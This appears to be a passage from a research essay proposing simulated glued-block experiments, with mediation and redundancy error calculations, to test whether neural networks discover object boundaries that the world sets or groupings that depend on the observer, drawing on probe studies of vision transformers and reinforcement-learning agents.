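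Suppose five identical blocks, A to E, lie side by side, and each can slide forwards or backwards. A and B are glued together, and so are C, D and E. In each run the simulator moves the two glued bodies by independent random amounts, with a standard deviation of 100 mm. It records the position of each half of each block with an error of 1 mm. The earlier example of a block on a rail used the same numbers, so its results apply here too. The latent for each group is the position of every body in it, rounded to 10 mm.

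| Candidate grouping | Bits two parts of a group still share (mediation error) | Bits of doubt about a group's latent after seeing one part (redundancy error) | Most bits that parts of different groups share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB and CDE | 1.1 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Five separate blocks | 1.1 | 0.26 | 6.1 |
| One group of five | 1.1 | 5.6 | 0 |
| ABC and DE | 1.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 |

Only the grouping that matches the glue does well in every column. Using a constant as the latent for the group of five would remove its redundancy error but raise the mediation error to 6.1 bits. Without the last column, five separate blocks would look as good as the two glued bodies.

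A computer can score all 52 ways to group the five blocks, and every way to group their ten halves. With larger scenes, the experimenter would have to score a sample that includes deliberately bad groupings, such as half of A with half of D. The calculation should also use several lists of parts, such as corners, random points on the surface and small cubes of wood. If the best grouping depends on the list, the result reflects the choice of list as much as the blocks.

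A loose joint gives a range of cases between perfect glue and no glue. Two blocks share 5.9 bits of information if the joint lets them shift relative to each other by about 1 mm, 4.9 bits at 3 mm, 3.3 at 10 mm, 1.8 at 30 mm and 0.5 at 100 mm. As with the chair's loose leg, the theory sets no threshold for when the blocks become separate objects, but it predicts the order in which a learner should separate them. A learner that treats blocks with a 10 mm joint as separate objects should do the same for blocks with a 30 mm joint. Experimenters can test this prediction without choosing a tolerance.

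*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) has already grouped the parts of simulations using their recorded states, without images or outlines. Its algorithm labels each part at each moment as object, surroundings or the boundary between them. Under these labels, the object and its surroundings must affect each other only through the boundary. The algorithm is also weighted toward simple descriptions of how everything moves.

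One test was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball swinging into one end makes the ball at the other end swing out. Balls that moved together always got the same label, but the algorithm commonly found two different divisions. In the more common one, the object is whichever balls are moving, so it jumps from one end of the cradle to the other even though no ball travels that distance. In the other, the still balls are the boundary, the ball at one end is the object and the ball at the other end is the surroundings.

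This result is a problem for the view that there is a single best grouping, since the data and the method were the same each time. It is less of a problem for the view that there are a few good ones. The paper doesn't calculate mediation or redundancy errors, so we don't know whether both divisions would do well by that measure. The moving-ball division would probably need a latent that describes a pattern, like the flame or the glider, because no fixed set of balls belongs to it. Experimenters using a set of blocks should list every grouping with low errors beforehand, since a learner might find any of them.

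### Reading groupings out of a network

The next step is to train networks that have no slots. Some could predict the next frame, while others could fill in hidden patches, match different views of a scene or push blocks for a reward. The experimenter then has to find out, without supplying the answer, how each network groups the blocks.

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) looked for grouping by object in ordinary vision networks. These networks cut a photograph into square patches and compute a list of numbers for each. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to judge from two patches' numbers whether the patches belong to the same object. A probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6 percent of the time.

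| Network | How it learned | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (large) | Matching views of the same picture | 90.2 |
| Supervised network | Labels for whole pictures | 84.2 |
| CLIP | Matching pictures with captions | 82.9 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3 |

None of these networks has slots, so a learner can track which patches go together without them. The low score for MAE suggests that the training task matters, as it did for the networks trained on video from cameras worn on children's heads. Li and colleagues also found that removing the information about which patches go together made a network worse at its training task, which is evidence that the network uses it.

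However, the probe learned from outlines that people had drawn, so its success shows only that the human grouping can be recovered from the network. Other groupings might be just as easy to recover. To check this, researchers could train the same probe on a false grouping, such as one that joins the right half of each block to the left half of its neighbour. If the probe does nearly as well, the network doesn't favour the true grouping.

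Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probe's accuracy depends strongly on distance. For pairs of patches on the same object, it fell from 97.5 percent on objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6 percent on objects of more than 64. Comparing objects of similar size showed that the distance between the patches explained most of this. The probability of a "same object" answer fell roughly as

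P(d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c,

where d is the distance in patches, λ is the distance over which the first term shrinks to 37 percent, and c is a level that remains however far apart the patches are. For one network and a large collection of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43.

If the networks represented a chair as a unit, they should connect its two ends as firmly as two neighbouring spots on the seat, so this is evidence against reading the probe's 90 percent as proof that they represent whole objects. Singal also found that the probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. That weakness would be a serious problem in an experiment with identical blocks. A fair test would compare glued and loose blocks that look the same, touch in the same way and are the same distance apart.

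Size estimates from a probe also need care. Singal used three kinds of probe, and all of them showed the decline with distance, but for one network the size of the drop ranged from 0.19 to 0.44. A result should therefore hold for several ways of reading the network:

- Group patches with similar descriptions, and compare the results at every threshold instead of picking the best one.
- Use virtual pokes, as with SpelkeNet, although they build in the assumption that objects move together.
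- Replace the internal description of some patches with the description of the same patches from another run, and see whether the network still predicts a coherent scene. If blocks A and B are one unit for the network, replacing A alone should cause more errors than replacing both.

The network of Miyato and colleagues offers yet another way. Its units behave like coupled pendulums. In the simplest version, each unit i has an angle θᵢ that changes at the rate

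dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ),

where ωᵢ is the unit's own speed and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its link with unit j. A positive link pulls two units into step and a negative one pushes them apart. The network learns the links, and units that describe the same object tend to end up in step. This doesn't require a fixed number of slots. But the design still favours clusters, as Miyato and colleagues acknowledge when they compare the process to clustering, so it should be one learner among several.

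### Four things to change

Once the errors are calculated and the ways of reading are fixed, the experimenter can change the world or the learner and see which groupings result. The table gives the predictions of each view's strong form.

| What changes | If the world sets the boundaries | Result against this | If the observer sets the boundaries | Result against this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which identical blocks are glued | Groupings follow the glue, in the order of the calculated errors | Learners predict the motion well but group the blocks in some other way | Learners of different designs group the same glued blocks differently | Very different designs all switch groupings at the same joints |
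| Sensors | Groupings agree on every block whose position both sensors reveal | Groupings cut across each other on those blocks | Groupings differ even on those blocks | Groupings agree on those blocks |
| Task | Narrow learners pick different groupings from the low-error list, and general ones can use nearly all of it | Equally capable general learners use different boundaries | Boundaries follow the reward, even through the middle of a block | Learners keep whole blocks even when the reward concerns pieces of them |
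| Resolution and time step | Boundaries appear or vanish as the errors change, but don't move | A boundary moves into the middle of a solid block | Groupings change with the number of pixels or frames even when the errors don't | Groupings stay the same whenever the errors do |

**Glue.** The blocks should look identical and show no joins, so a learner can discover the glue only from motion. A harder version adds misleading paint, with a line across the middle of each block and none where two loose blocks meet. Most people who think objects depend on the observer would agree that glue matters, so this experiment mainly checks whether learners respond to the calculated errors at all.

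Denil, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) ran a similar experiment in *Learning to Perform Physics Experiments via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated a tower of five blocks that always started in the same arrangement. In each round, the program joined randomly chosen blocks together, and an agent had to push the tower and then report how many separate bodies it contained. The agents learned to do this almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the agents' chosen pushes with random ones, the agents took longer to answer and made more mistakes.

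This shows that general-purpose networks can detect invisible joints by acting on them. But Denil and colleagues rewarded the agents for counting the separate bodies, so the agents had to find them to succeed. The count also doesn't determine which blocks are joined. If the blocks form a single column and bolts join only neighbours, five blocks can make three bodies in six ways. A more informative experiment would reward agents for something else, such as predicting where the top block will land, and then test whether they have worked out which blocks are joined.

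One learner could receive colour pictures, another distances from a depth camera, and a third the forces on a simulated hand. Before training, the experimenter should recalculate the errors from what each sensor records. If two loose blocks are too close together for a coarse depth camera to separate, both views are consistent with that learner merging them. Comparing two sensors therefore helps decide between the views only when both can locate the blocks.

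Denil and colleagues' agents did about equally well with the blocks' positions as with 84-by-84-pixel images, although fewer training settings worked with images. In another partial test, Venkatesh and colleagues trained a version of PSI on colour images without motion arrows. Its overlap on SpelkeBench was 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the version with arrows. The difference could mean that the two networks divide scenes differently or that the one without arrows is less accurate, and one average score isn't enough to tell which. ClevrTex already includes a depth image for every scene, so someone could train the same network on colour and on depth with little extra work, though only for still scenes.

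One learner could be rewarded for moving the whole row of blocks through a gap, another for counting bodies, and another for placing a single block. These tasks all use groupings from the low-error list. The experiment also needs a task about a region with no physical boundary, such as keeping the right half of B and the left half of C inside a marked area. A learner with only this task might well represent the region as a unit, as Harwood's pixel agents would. Other learners would be given this task along with a hundred others. If they represent B and C and calculate the region from them, their purposes are combining existing units. If equally capable learners in this group divide the blocks at different places, that counts against Wentworth's claim about general learners.

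The probe results for MAE suggest that the training task affects how well a human grouping can be recovered, but the networks were also trained on different image datasets, so the task wasn't the only difference between them. The results also don't show which boundaries MAE uses instead, if it uses any.

**Resolution and time step.** Suppose two blocks are joined by a soft glue that lets them drift apart at random, by about 1 mm in a second, 10 mm in 100 seconds and 100 mm in 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours). The blocks then share 5.9 bits of information after a second, 3.3 after 100 seconds and 0.5 after three hours. A learner that sees ten frames a second should treat them as one body, while a learner that sees one frame every three hours should treat them as two. Both answers would fit the same physics. It would count against the first view if learners with the same time step disagreed,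 or if a learner's choice depended on how many frames it saw rather than how much time they covered.

Denil and colleagues trained an agent that acted every 0.1 seconds, then tested it with steps as short as 0.01 seconds. Its accuracy fell only slightly, and it waited about the same amount of simulated time before answering, even when this took ten times as many steps. The agent had therefore learned to wait for the blocks to fall rather than count steps. But the bolts were rigid at every step length, so the correct grouping never changed.

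The distance effect in the probe suggests that results will depend on image resolution. Doubling a picture's width and height in pixels while keeping the patches the same size would put two ends of a block 12 patches apart instead of 6. With λ at 5.5, the part of the signal that depends on distance would fall from 34 percent of its maximum to 11 percent, even though the scene is the same. Singal didn't run this test, and a network might adjust to larger pictures. If the effect is real, it would support the view that these networks' groupings depend partly on the observer.

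None of these studies compared mediation and redundancy errors from a simulator with the groupings inside trained networks. None trained networks on the same simulated blocks and compared the networks' boundaries across sensors, tasks or time steps. Denil and colleagues came closest for glued blocks, but they measured counts rather than boundaries.

### Controls

Three runs per condition, the usual number in this field, are too few. On CLEVR, Slot Attention's overlap score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 25 points. The average of three such runs has a standard error of about 14 points, and reducing that to 2.5 would take about 100 runs. With so few runs, a difference between two sensors could easily come from the random starting weights. The experimenter should also report every run, because keeping only the best ones would hide learners that settle on another grouping.

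Limited capacity could also cause agreement. Five loose blocks need 30 numbers for their positions and orientations, while the two glued bodies need 12. A network that can pass on only 12 numbers has to treat the glued blocks as single bodies to predict well. A network that can pass on 30 could store every block separately, so if it still used two units, that would be stronger evidence that objects are natural abstractions. Each experiment should therefore include networks of several capacities, some far larger than the task requires.

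The learners should also have different architectures, such as convolutional networks, Transformers and networks of oscillators, because 50 copies of one design could agree just because they share that design. Each architecture needs two controls. One is an untrained network with random weights, which shows how much of the grouping comes from the architecture and the method used to read the grouping out. The other is a network trained on a world where the program changes the glue at random between frames, so that no lasting grouping helps.

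Finally, learners should be compared only if they predict the blocks' motion about equally well, including in new situations, because a network that hasn't learned the physics isn't evidence against either view. As with the robots and the chairs, the experimenter has to set this standard before looking at the groupings, and should publish the ranking of candidate groupings at the same time.

### What a renderer can't show

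Even if every result favoured the first view, the experiments would show only that learners find object boundaries in a world that has them. A typical physics simulator starts from a list of rigid bodies written by a programmer. The programmer therefore decides how matter is divided into objects, whereas in a real kitchen that depends on chemical bonds, joints and the habits of the people who live there. The programmer also decides how often blocks move separately, and the calculated errors depend on that. More realistic simulators can make wood bend and crack, but someone still has to choose how often it cracks and what forces act on it.

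A failure would be more informative than a success. If capable learners disagreed about five glued blocks, where the best grouping is better by several bits, it would be hard to argue that they must agree about a pile of laundry. Success with blocks would be weaker evidence about laundry. Slot Attention's score, for example, fell from 95.9 to 62.4 when only the surfaces and shapes of a few solids on a flat floor changed.

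To find out whether real rooms have the required structure, researchers could attach small markers to the furniture, dishes and clothes in a number of homes, track the markers for months, and calculate the same errors from the recordings. The homes would have to differ a good deal. Researchers would also have to place the markers at random, because someone who puts one on each cup has already decided what counts as an object.
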